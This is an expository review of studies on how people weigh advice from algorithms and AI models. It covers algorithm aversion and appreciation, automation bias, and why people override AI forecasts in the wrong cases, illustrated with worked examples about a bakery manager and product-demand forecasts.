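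Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, studied people answering questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from one of two 2024 models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers could rule out complete correlation neglect, but could not measure the extent of partial neglect because the overlap was small, at an estimated 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama. Too little trust was a clearer problem. People with GPT-4o got 85.1 percent of the answers right, compared with 88.4 percent for GPT-4o alone.

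The two errors can partly cancel out, because double-counting shared evidence does less damage when a person gives the AI little weight than when they trust it fully. Kong and colleagues therefore caution against simply encouraging people to trust an AI more, which can make them less accurate when the AI is weak and mostly repeats what they know.

### Measuring what each side adds

An organisation with good records can find out whether its staff know things the AI does not. A hospital, for instance, could train one model to predict patients' outcomes from the AI's inputs, and a second to predict them from the same inputs plus the doctors' decisions. If the second model predicts better on new patients, the decisions contain something the inputs lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes this kind of comparison. The first model has to extract everything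 useful from the inputs, or better reasoning by the doctors will look like local information.

The same paper proves that an explanation of the AI's advice adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the AI's inputs, since the explanation is calculated from those inputs and the prediction. It may still help real people notice what is in the inputs, but a judge should not count the advice and its explanation as two pieces of evidence.

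Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much new information could add to existing decisions. They calculate the best result anyone could get from the decisions and the new information together, then subtract the best result from the decisions alone. For chest X-rays, AI predictions added information to radiologists' reports, and the reports added information to the predictions of all five AI models tested.

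They also tested whether the measure could identify the more helpful of two AI models. 421 people guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. The two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 percent. One used the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, both of which the researchers had disguised from participants. According to the measure, adding this model's predictions could reduce the error of someone who made ideal use of people's guesses by 4.6 percentage points, while adding the other's could reduce it by only 2.0.

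The model with more to add did help more, but only slightly, reducing people's errors by 6.2 points compared with 6.0 for the other. (Both figures can exceed the theoretical ones because real people don't make ideal use of their own guesses.) That model's advantage was clearer when the screen also highlighted the facts that contributed most of the information people lacked. With highlighting, it reduced errors by 6.9 points, compared with 6.0 when it gave no explanation.

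What an advisor adds can be measured, but people may not use it. Guo and colleagues analysed an earlier study in which over 5,000 people tried to recognise deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the available information, and the unaided human decisions about 15 percent. The decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30 percent.

### Rough numbers and cheap checks

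The person deciding only needs to know whether a cue's likelihood ratio is above the break-even point, which is the threshold odds divided by the odds before the cue. Few people know the exact ratio for anything they see on the road, and nobody has counted how often untracked mud lies on passable and impassable roads. But the break-even point in the road example is about 10, so a driver should turn back even if they can't say whether the mud is 15 or 50 times likelier on an impassable road.

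Even with the right figures, people don't seem to do this calculation in their heads. Kovach and colleagues asked 377 Americans to judge whether people in photographs were over 21, then showed them an AI's answer and let them revise. Half had information about the AI's accuracy, including how often it gave each answer for people over and under 21, which is enough to work out a likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 4, someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent should move to 80 percent, while someone who starts at 2 percent should move only to about 8. With or without the accuracy information, participants moved furthest when the AI contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of, and less when they had been unsure. This is the reverse of what the odds rule prescribes, though it might be wise if their certainty was misplaced.

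Doctors' intuitive thresholds can also be far from the calculated ones. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed studies of how likely tuberculosis has to be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Most doctors said between 20 and 50 percent, but calculations from the benefits and harms of treatment gave 2 to 3 percent. The doctors' estimates of the separate risks were close to those in the medical literature, so the gap seems to arise when they combine them. Doctors may feel worse about harm from treatment than about harm from untreated disease. De Rooij and colleagues don't treat the calculated figure as simply correct, because it can leave out regret and the pressure on a clinic's resources.

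A quick check makes much of this precision unnecessary. Suppose the detour takes 20 minutes, and the driver could spend two minutes walking ahead to look. Looking reveals 95 percent of impassable roads and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of good ones. If a crash is as bad as 10,000 detours, a driver who has seen the mud can expect to lose the equivalent of 40 minutes by going on, 20 by turning back, and just over 4 by looking first. A driver who has seen nothing unusual should still go on, because the expected loss is 2 minutes, compared with 2.3 for looking first.

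The check also lowers the break-even likelihood ratio from about 10 to about 1.2, so almost any genuine warning sign justifies getting out to look. Turning back without looking is better only when the chance that the road is impassable is above about 1 in 560, because looking misses one impassable road in twenty.

De Rooij and colleagues describe the same three options in medicine, which are to treat, test first or do neither. A test is useful only if its result could change the decision, and even then it may not be worth doing if it is expensive, invasive or in short supply. On a busy road at night, getting out to look may be more dangerous than driving on or taking the detour.

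## How much weight people give to advice from algorithms

Psychologists use an experiment called the judge-advisor system, which dates from the 1990s, to measure how far people follow advice. A participant, called the judge, estimates something, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final estimate, which can be the same as the first.

Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, ran a typical judge–advisor experiment with 189 students. Each student estimated the distance by air between two European capitals and rated their confidence. Two of the three groups then saw an earlier participant's estimate and gave a final estimate and confidence rating. They did this for 20 pairs of cities, after practising on 10 pairs without advice. The third group also made two estimates each time but saw no advice, so the researchers could separate the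 effect of advice from the effect of thinking twice.

The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a student first estimates the distance from London to Rome as 1,000 km, the advisor estimates 1,500 km, and the student's final estimate is 1,200 km. The student has moved 200 km of the 500 km towards the advisor's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if the student had ignored the advice and 1 if the student had copied it.

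The measure has some gaps. A student who moves away from the advice, to 900 km, gets a weight of −0.2. Researchers usually record this as 0, which makes the average slightly too high. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is undefined, even if the agreement made the student much more confident. The formula also doesn't measure what people learn from advice. Schultze and colleagues found that good advice on some pairs of cities improved students' first estimates for later pairs.

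### Why people favour their own estimates

The average weight of advice is 0.39 across 129 datasets from such experiments, with 346 separate results and 17,296 participants. The true figure may be a little lower, because some studies that found low weights seem to have gone unpublished.

If a person and their advisor are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight for each estimate is 0.5. People usually give their own estimate more weight than that, which is called egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's. This fits the finding that people rely more on advice when a question is hard or when they say they know little about it.

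Overconfidence probably contributes too. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence in an estimate that nobody had made yet. People rating their own future estimate gave it an average of 2.86, while those rating another participant's gave it 2.53. They could not yet have had reasons for an answer, so access to their own reasons can't explain the difference.

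Discounting advice can also be sensible, since the advisor may be dishonest or careless, or the judge may misunderstand the advice. In computer simulations of evolution, discounting emerged as a good strategy when any of these was possible. A judge with local information has a further reason to discount, because the best weight is 0.5 only if the advisor's estimate is as good as the judge's. An average weight of 0.39 is therefore too low for students guessing distances, but it might be too high for a bakery manager who has just heard about a burst pipe that the advisor doesn't know about.

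The researchers who pooled the 129 datasets compared possible influences on the weight, and only information suggesting how good the advice was had an independent effect. People gave a weight of 0.48 to advisors whose description suggested high quality, such as experts, 0.37 to those with a neutral description and 0.32 to those who sounded poor. The difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant. The judge's age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. The comparison left out the advice's actual accuracy because the researchers knew it for only 35 percent of the results.

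Listening more to an expert is reasonable, but the label "expert" usually stays the same from case to case, so it can't help a judge notice when the expert lacks an important fact.

People's responses to advice also vary widely around the average. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 judgments from 49 studies with a "dual-hurdle" model, which treats the response to advice as two steps. People first decline the advice, adopt it completely or decide to compromise, and those who compromise then choose how far to move. Overall, people most often compromised and seldom adopted advice completely, but in some studies they declined it more often than they compromised.

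An average of 0.4 could therefore come from ten people who each move 40 percent of the way, or from four who copy the advice and six who ignore it. Himmelstein (2022) found the same three clusters in data from Logg and colleagues. Himmelstein also reanalyzed another study and found that people gave less weight to advice very close to their own estimate or very far from it. People are right to discount distant advice when a local fact explains the distance, but the distance may instead come from their own bad guess.

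### What happens after people see an algorithm err

The best-known evidence on algorithms comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Algorithm aversion means relying on an algorithm less than on a human whose advice is no better. In the first of five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. For each of a series of real students, they read eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well the student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

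The researchers split people into four groups. One group made 15 predictions and learned the right answers, another saw the model's 15 predictions with the right answers, a third did both, and the control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the right answer.

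The model was the better choice in all five studies. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90 to 97 percent larger in a task that involved ranking US states by their number of departing air passengers. Of the people who saw both sets of predictions, 83 percent saw the model do better. Yet in all four studies that compared the groups, people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not.

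People seem to have lost more confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes than in themselves after seeing their own larger ones. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen its results. Confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people had also expected far too much of the model. In the larger air travel study, the control group thought it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right.

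Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later suggested another explanation, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* They think people will take risks for a chance of exceptional accuracy, which a more variable human forecaster seems to offer, and may not dislike algorithms as such. The air travel results don't fit this well. Participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get an answer exactly right, but seeing its mistakes still put them off.

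Participants in the admissions task also rated people as better than the model at detecting exceptions. The model had the same eight facts as the participants, so no exceptions could have come from local information, though some may have been hidden in those facts. The choice of whether to use the model applied to all ten students, so participants could not follow it for some and overrule it for others.

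### A little control over the result

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested what happens when people can change a model's predictions. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32 percent chose the model. The share was 76 percent when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent when they could replace 10 of the 20 predictions.

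How much people could adjust a model's predictions hardly affected their willingness to use it. In a second study, with 816 people, 47 percent chose a model they could not change. That rose to 71 percent when they could adjust its predictions by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and to 68 percent when the limit was 2. Two percentiles is too little to correct a serious error, so people apparently cared more about having some say in the result than about being able to fix mistakes. The option to adjust predictions by up to five percentiles had a similar effect when the advice came from another person. It raised the share who chose a past participant's predictions from 21 to 41 percent, and the share who chose a model's from 46 to 69 percent.

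A third study, with 818 people, tested whether limits on adjustment improve accuracy. In the second round of predictions, people who chose to adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles were wrong by 17.9 on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust them freely and 18.2 for those who left them alone. People picked their own method, so these groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers randomly assigned which kind of adjustment people could choose, and those offered limited adjustment were more accurate.

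None of these people knew anything about the students that the model didn't. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. If the bakery manager could change the software's recommendation by at most 10 loaves, the bakery would still bake 110 loaves on the day the office block was closed.

### The same number with a different label

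Logg and colleagues found that people relied on advice more when it was said to come from an algorithm than from a person. They call this algorithm appreciation, the opposite of algorithm aversion. Within each experiment, they showed all participants the same advice and varied only how they described its source. In the first three experiments both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of many people's estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

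| What people estimated | Number of judges | Weight of advice described as human | Weight of advice described as algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The photograph again, with advice from "another participant" or an algorithm | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

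In the last of these experiments, another 52 people chose their advisor, and 39 of them picked the algorithm. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give the algorithm 14 percentage points less weight than the human advice, but people gave it about 12 points more.

People who give an algorithm more weight than a person can still underuse it. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 people. They gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been best. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, when the best weight was close to 1 because an average of 314 estimates is much more reliable than one guess. They therefore fell further short of the best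 weight with the algorithm.

People preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the air travel task and, before anyone had seen either side's results, asked them whose estimate should determine their bonus. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88 percent picked the algorithm, compared with 66 percent of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves.

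The preference for algorithmic advice also disappeared among experts. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government. The public again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm, but the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. With algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's, and Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the advice reduced their accuracy.

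That conclusion depends on forecasts of only three events. The researchers measured the advice's accuracy with Brier scores, which run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla's sales of electric cars in 2016 and 0.42 on when Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union. It scored 1.55 on whether a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016, because it gave sanctions a 12 percent chance and they were imposed on 29 December.

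Copying the advice each time gives an average of 0.68 across these three scores, which is worse than the 0.50 someone would have scored by answering 50 percent to every question. The professionals may still have been too stubborn, but three events are not enough to show it.

### Why the findings differ

The results of Dietvorst and Logg are less contradictory than the terms "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's results either preferred it to a human forecaster or were roughly indifferent between the two. People also favour an algorithm less when the alternative is their own estimate than when it is a stranger's, so experiments that use the participant's own estimate will find more apparent aversion. Some of this apparent aversion is ordinary overconfidence, which would affect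 how people treat human advice as well.

People's stated preferences may not match the advice they use. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) notes that people choosing between sources tend to prefer algorithms for objective, numerical tasks and humans for subjective ones. This preference often does not appear in judge-advisor experiments. For example, Logg's participants gave the algorithm more weight even when predicting romantic attraction.

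Having to act on the advice can matter too. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people deciding whether to follow advice generally preferred it to come from a human, while those who only evaluated it had no clear preference. For instance, people were more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommended it, but rated an AI's plan just as highly when they didn't have to follow it. The deciders' preference was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Few people have a personal stake in a stranger's weight or next week's song charts, which may be one reason Logg and colleagues found no preference for human advice.

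*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), another meta-analysis, attributes the conflict to differences between tasks. According to MIT Sloan, it covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and found that people preferred AI when it seemed more capable than a human and the task did not call for a personal approach. Tasks call for a personal approach partly because facts about the individual matter, so reluctance to use AI for them may be a rough response to missing local information. But this reluctance applies to a whole type of task, even though the missing information may matter in only a few cases.

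Studies find that aversion to AI is small on average. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of research on 76,142 people and found that consumers responded less favourably to AI by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It argues that this resistance is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

The weight people give to advice from language models is harder to measure because much of that advice is prose. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes that users can accept only part of a response. Someone who asks a chatbot for a travel plan might keep the route, change the hotels and skip the museum, and the formula can't express those choices as a weight. Researchers can still compare accuracy on questions with right answers. Kong and colleagues did this with people who had help from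 GPT-4o and found that they would have done better if they had followed its advice more often.

### Automation bias

People can also follow a machine too readily, which is called automation bias. The judge-advisor method probably understates this bias, because judges have to think about the question and commit to an answer before they see any advice. At work, the recommendation may already be on the screen when a person opens the case.

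In a 2016 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, one group saw a model's prediction for each student before making their own, and could use it as much as they liked. Their predictions differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who had not seen the model's predictions. Seeing the model's answer first helped in this case because it kept people from making very large errors. But if the model had been badly wrong about a student, the same influence would have drawn people towards the error.

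The age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues came closer to testing automation bias. People changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted something they were nearly certain of, even though they could still see the photograph and the AI's answer gave them no new details to look for. This could be partly because people who start out nearly certain have more room to change their beliefs, but the result suggests that someone can give advice too little weight on average and still give in to it when they have good evidence against it.

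### Following advice in the right cases

Most of these experiments cannot show whether people use local information well, because the participants had none. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that if people and AI excel at different kinds of cases, people have to learn when to rely on themselves and when to rely on the AI.

People can have the same average weight of advice but differ in how well they tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose three bakery managers each receive ten recommendations, two of which are badly wrong for a reason the manager has heard about. The first manager copies the eight good recommendations and ignores the two bad ones. The second copies both bad ones and six of the good ones, and ignores the other two. The third always moves 80 percent of the way from their own estimate to the software's figure, a pattern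 called constant weighting. All three have an average weight of advice of 0.8, but only the first has used the local information properly.

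## Why people override in the wrong cases

Someone who uses constant weighting gives the bakery software's figure as much weight on the day the office block is closed as on any other day. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people are biased towards treating algorithms this way, which they call naïve advice weighting. They expected the same person to follow the algorithm too closely when they have valuable local information and to depart from it too far when they don't.

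Algorithm aversion and automation bias can't easily explain that pattern, because each accounts for only one of the two errors.

### One missing number

Balakrishnan and colleagues, who first circulated their results in a 2022 working paper, tested the idea online. Participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's prediction for each. Demand followed a formula:

demand = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B + noise.

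Features A and B are numbers that describe the product, and the noise is unpredictable variation. The algorithm used only Feature A, so Feature B was the participants' local information. The algorithm's forecast was 131 + 1.6A, which is the best possible forecast from Feature A alone if Feature B averages zero.

Suppose Feature A is 50 for two products, so the algorithm forecasts 211 for both. Feature B is 100 for one product and 8 for the other. A participant makes a rough guess for each product, then takes a simple average of the guess and the forecast.

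| | Feature B is 100 | Feature B is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 211 | 211 |
| Participant's first guess | 270 | 240 |
| Average of the two | 240.5 | 225.5 |
| Best possible forecast | 286 | 217 |

When Feature B is 100, the participant should add 75 to the algorithm's forecast but adds only 29.5. When Feature B is 8, the participant should add 6 but adds 14.5, and ends up further from the best forecast than the algorithm was. The participant does override more when there is more reason to, but far too little in the first case and too much in the second.

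Averaging cannot produce 286, because 286 is not between 211 and 270. The closest the participant can get is 270, by giving the algorithm a weight of 0. For the other product, a weight of about 0.79 would give 217. The two products need very different weights, so a participant who uses the same weight for both will be wrong about at least one of them.

Persuading the participant to trust the algorithm more would improve the answer when Feature B is 8 but worsen it when Feature B is 100. With a weight of 0.7, the final answers would be 228.7 and 219.7. Many known ways to increase reliance on algorithms probably have this limitation. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of the journal issue containing the paper by Balakrishnan and colleagues, describes two. In one experiment, the share of managers willing to delegate hiring decisions to an algorithm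 rose from 34 to 50 percent when they learned how well they had done at hiring. In another, people estimating Airbnb prices relied more on algorithmic advice when their pay depended on their performance. Neither feedback on past results nor performance pay shows people which recommendations are missing information.

### What averaging does to a private fact

Even a participant who made no mistakes would lose accuracy by averaging their own forecast with the algorithm's. Their forecast would be 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B, and the average would be 131 + 1.6A + 0.375B, which halves the effect of Feature B because the algorithm omits it. With Feature A at 50 and Feature B at 100, averaging would change the participant's correct forecast of 286 to 248.5.

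*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that averages in general give the right weight to what every forecaster knows and too little to what only some of them know. Giving one forecaster more weight only partly fixes this, because a forecast is a single number and the extra weight applies to both the shared and the private information in it. A participant who gives their own guess more weight to make Feature B count for more also gives more weight to any mistake they made in judging Feature A.

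Averaging has a good reputation because it works well when people's errors are random and cancel out. The same paper mentions a case in which the average of many guesses at a weight was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. But when the algorithm's forecast is too low because it leaves out a fact, a person who knows the fact gains nothing by moving their own forecast towards the algorithm's.

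Constant weighting differs from correlation neglect, in which a person counts shared evidence twice. Someone who averages their own estimate with the AI's correctly counts the shared evidence once, but gives too little weight to what only they know.

A short formula gives the cost of keeping the weight constant. Let d be the true effect of the local fact, s the standard deviation of the random errors in the person's first guesses, and w the weight of advice. The average squared distance between the final answer and the best possible forecast is then

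w²d² + (1 − w)²s².

The first term is the loss from giving up part of the local fact, and the second is the loss from keeping part of one's own error. The best weight on the AI's advice is s²/(s² + d²), where s is the size of one's own error and d is the value of the local fact. If s is 20, the best weight is 0.07 when d is 75 and 0.92 when d is 6.

Suppose a local fact has an effect of 75 on half the products and 6 on the other half. The best single weight on the AI's advice is 0.12, which gives a typical error (the square root of the average squared distance) of about 19. Adjusting the weight for each product lowers that to about 14. If only one product in 20 has the large effect, the best single weight is 0.56, and the typical error is about 13, compared with about 7 when the weight is adjusted. Using a constant weight raises the error by roughly 30 percent in the even mixture and by nearly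 90 percent when the important facts are rare. Broken-leg cues are rare by definition, so a habit that adds little error in ordinary work can add a lot in the cases where the person is most needed.

### The first experiment

The first experiment had 359 participants. One group had weak local information about every product, another had strong information about every product, and the rest had a mixture.

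Giving the algorithm a constant weight makes sense for people whose local information is always weak or always strong. People whose information was strong for some products and weak for others needed to give the algorithm less weight when their information was strong and more when it was weak, but they gave it similar weight in both cases. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that this increased prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

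Some of this may not be bias. A participant who doesn't know what the algorithm uses can't tell whether the forecast already includes Feature B. If their guess is 270 and the forecast is 211, the algorithm may have missed something, or the participant may have misjudged the product, so choosing a number between the two is reasonable.

Participants received immediate feedback, so someone who kept track of it could have noticed that the algorithm's largest misses came when Feature B was extreme. But this required comparing results across only 20 products, with noise hiding part of the pattern, and most people would probably not manage it without taking notes.

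People may also decide early how much weight to give an AI's prediction and then stop thinking about it. In an online experiment described in an INSEAD working paper, *Does Autonomy Make People Try Less Hard?*, people who were completely free to set that weight tended to stay close to the one they had started with. The experiment did not compare cases with strong and weak local information, but it suggests that freedom to change the weight isn't enough to make people change it.

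### One sentence about the inputs

The second experiment, with 521 participants, tested input disclosure, which means telling the judge which facts the advisor uses. Telling participants in a single sentence that the algorithm used only Feature A reduced prediction error by 25 percent.

Participants learned from the sentence only which part of their knowledge was missing from the forecast. They were not told how either feature affected demand, how the algorithm calculated its forecast, or how accurate it was. Knowing what was missing, they could depart from the forecast when Feature B was extreme and stay close to it when Feature B was middling. Balakrishnan and colleagues stress that this worked although the algorithm remained a black box. This is encouraging for complex models, because developers who cannot explain how a model reaches its answers can often still list its inputs.

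The researchers also told participants how much data the algorithm had learned from, but this did not help them distinguish between the two kinds of case. The amount of training data is a clue to the algorithm's general quality and is the same for every product, so it can justify more or less trust overall but can't help anyone decide where to override. Disclosing it also may not address the usual cause of too little trust. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found in a fact-checking experiment that people responded too little to an AI more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they doubted the AI.

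A rough calculation suggests that the sentence removed much of the error that constant weighting adds. If constant weighting raises error by 20 percent, a 17 percent cut would undo the increase, and if it raises error by 61 percent, a 38 percent cut would be needed. The 25 percent reduction falls between the two. However, the figures come from separate experiments, so they may not share a baseline.

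Revealing more about a forecast can make people's adjustments to it better or worse. Feddersen (2024) compared three designs for forecasting software that revealed different amounts about the forecast. The more open designs broke the forecast into components, typically the long-term trend and seasonal ups and downs. Showing people the components reduced the amount and variability of harmful adjustment. But when people could also change the components, their adjustments varied widely and were the most harmful of all. Participants' responses suggested that so much detail could overwhelm people who had no training in it.

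One likely reason is that the software had already estimated the trend and seasonal components from the data. A person who alters them is mostly overriding the software's analysis of data it already has, which people tend to do badly, rather than adding information it lacks. The participants were also happiest with the design that revealed the least, so a company that chose its forecasting software based on staff preference would have missed the design that did most to limit harmful adjustments. That design showed people the components but did not let them change them.

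### Adjusting in place of averaging

When people know which inputs an algorithm used, they can tell when to depart from its advice, but they may still do so by taking a weighted average of its prediction and their own. Balakrishnan and colleagues designed their third experiment to move people away from this weighting altogether, by having them use only their private information to decide how far to deviate from the algorithm. This reduced prediction error by 34 percent.

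In the worked example, a participant who adjusts in this way starts at 211 and estimates only how much Feature B should add. Suppose they think each point of Feature B adds 0.6, when it actually adds 0.75. They will predict 271 when Feature B is 100 and about 216 when it is 8. These predictions are 15 and about 1 away from the best forecasts, while the averages were 45.5 and 8.5 away. The participant doesn't use their opinion of the product as a whole, so the misjudgment that led to the guess of 240 doesn't affect their predictions.

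The adjustment doesn't have to be very accurate. It brings the forecast closer to the best one whenever it is in the right direction and less than twice the true effect. A participant who thought each point of Feature B was worth as little as 0.4 or as much as 1.4 would still improve on the algorithm in both cases.

The bakery manager can use the same method. Suppose the manager remembers a normal Friday as about 110 loaves, subtracts 40 for the closed office block, and gets 70. Averaging that with the software's 120 gives 95, which is too many. If the manager instead subtracts 40 from the software's 120, the answer is 80, and the faulty memory of a normal Friday doesn't affect it.

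An earlier paper, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021), explains why the wording of the question matters when an algorithm takes a human judgment as one of its inputs. People are usually asked for their own forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking instead how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm does not use. They prove that, because people make random errors, this question leads to more accurate predictions.

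Asking a person directly for the effect of their private information is more accurate than asking for a complete forecast and subtracting the software's forecast from it, because a complete forecast also contains the person's errors about the ordinary facts. The two methods would give the same result if people made no random errors. Suppose the manager's errors have a standard deviation of 20 loaves for normal sales and 10 loaves for the effect of a piece of local news. Subtracting the software's forecast from the manager's leaves both errors in the result, with a combined variance of 400 + 100 = 500. Asking directly for the effect of the news leaves a variance of only 100.

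A careful system would shrink the estimate towards zero, which reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. If the true effects of local news have a standard deviation of 30 loaves, the best use of the manager's complete forecast leaves a typical error of about 18 loaves, compared with about 9.5 for the best use of the direct answer.

Other designs let the person report what they expect and leave the final decision to a calculation. The special issue's introduction describes a method by Flicker that converts a manager's forecast into a range of possible demand, corrects for the manager's usual biases, and uses the result to improve the stock order. Across eight experiments, the method's orders did better than both those people placed themselves and those an algorithm placed without them. Some of the experiments gave people their private information as images or sounds, which matters because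 much local information isn't numerical. A manager may hear that the shop is busy without being able to say how many more loaves customers will buy.

People who don't know what the advice already includes may count the same fact twice when they adjust it. So a company that tells staff to adjust only for information the software lacks also has to tell them what information it uses.

### Other settings

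These experiments are strong evidence that constant weighting happens and that a simple remedy can reduce it, but the percentages come from one research team and one artificial task. Several features of that task made local information easier to use than it is at work. Feature B was always available as a number. In practice, no one tells a manager that a customer's remark about a burst pipe is information the algorithm lacks, so the manager has to recognise that it bears on the forecast before deciding how much weight to give it. The algorithm also lacked only one input, which could be disclosed in one sentence. A list of 200 inputs would give a manager more information, but the manager would have to work out what was missing from it.

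Immediate feedback could have made the results better or worse than they would be elsewhere. It gave participants a chance to discover the gap themselves, so people who hear about outcomes months later, or never, probably vary their weights even less. But people also learn from feedback how large an effect the local fact has, which they need to know to adjust well. A participant could learn the value of Feature B over 20 products, while the manager may never have seen the office block close before.

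The most important simplification is that the algorithm made ideal use of Feature A. This guarantees that departing from its forecast for any reason other than local information is a mistake, which favours a rule of adjusting only for that information. If the algorithm's forecasts were always 20 too low, it would predict 191 in the worked example. When Feature B is 8, the participant who adjusts for it would then say about 196, while the one who averages would say 215.5, close to the best forecast of 217. When Feature B is 100, adjusting is still better, by about 20. Averaging can cancel out some of an algorithm's own errors, which remain when people adjust only for a missing fact. The rule therefore suits an advisor that reasons well but lacks a fact better than one that reasons poorly.

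There is evidence that people similarly fail to distinguish correct from incorrect advice when it comes from a language model, though not that they give the advice a constant weight. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects, then revised their answers after seeing advice from a GPT model. The weight they gave the advice did not differ significantly with whether it was correct, whether it included a written justification, or whether the advisor was described as a human expert or a chatbot.

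The students had no private facts about the questions, only what they had learned, so they had less information for judging the model's answers than someone who can see Feature B. The model was also much weaker than current ones. People who trust a stronger model indiscriminately will make fewer mistakes on academic questions, because fewer of its answers are wrong. But a stronger model doesn't help when the user has left out a relevant fact, and its answer may be just as well written as it would be if the description were complete.

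Experience might help people use local information, because someone who has dealt with many closures knows roughly how one affects sales. It might also make them more confident in their own complete forecast, which they should leave out. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues were experts with real contextual information, and they still gave the AI's predictions too little weight. That weight was too low on average but may still have varied sensibly from patient to patient, so the finding doesn't establish that radiologists use a constant weight.

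## What happened when professionals were free to override

Professionals have experience that participants in an online forecasting task lack, and often have local information too. Some do choose better moments to override an AI, but in several workplaces employers would have done better if staff had simply followed the advice.

### People with AI, compared with either alone

On average, a person working with an AI does worse than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The researchers expressed each result in standard deviations so they could compare very different tasks. People with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better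 than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

The results depended largely on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

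Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Part of the difference may also be arithmetic. If the person and the AI make mistakes independently, then when only one of them is right, it is the person 61 percent of the time with the birds but only 31 percent with the hotel reviews. Overriding at random therefore does much less damage with the birds.

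We can learn little about local information from these averages. The researchers compared results by type of task, type of AI and whether the AI explained itself, but not by whether people knew something the AI didn't.

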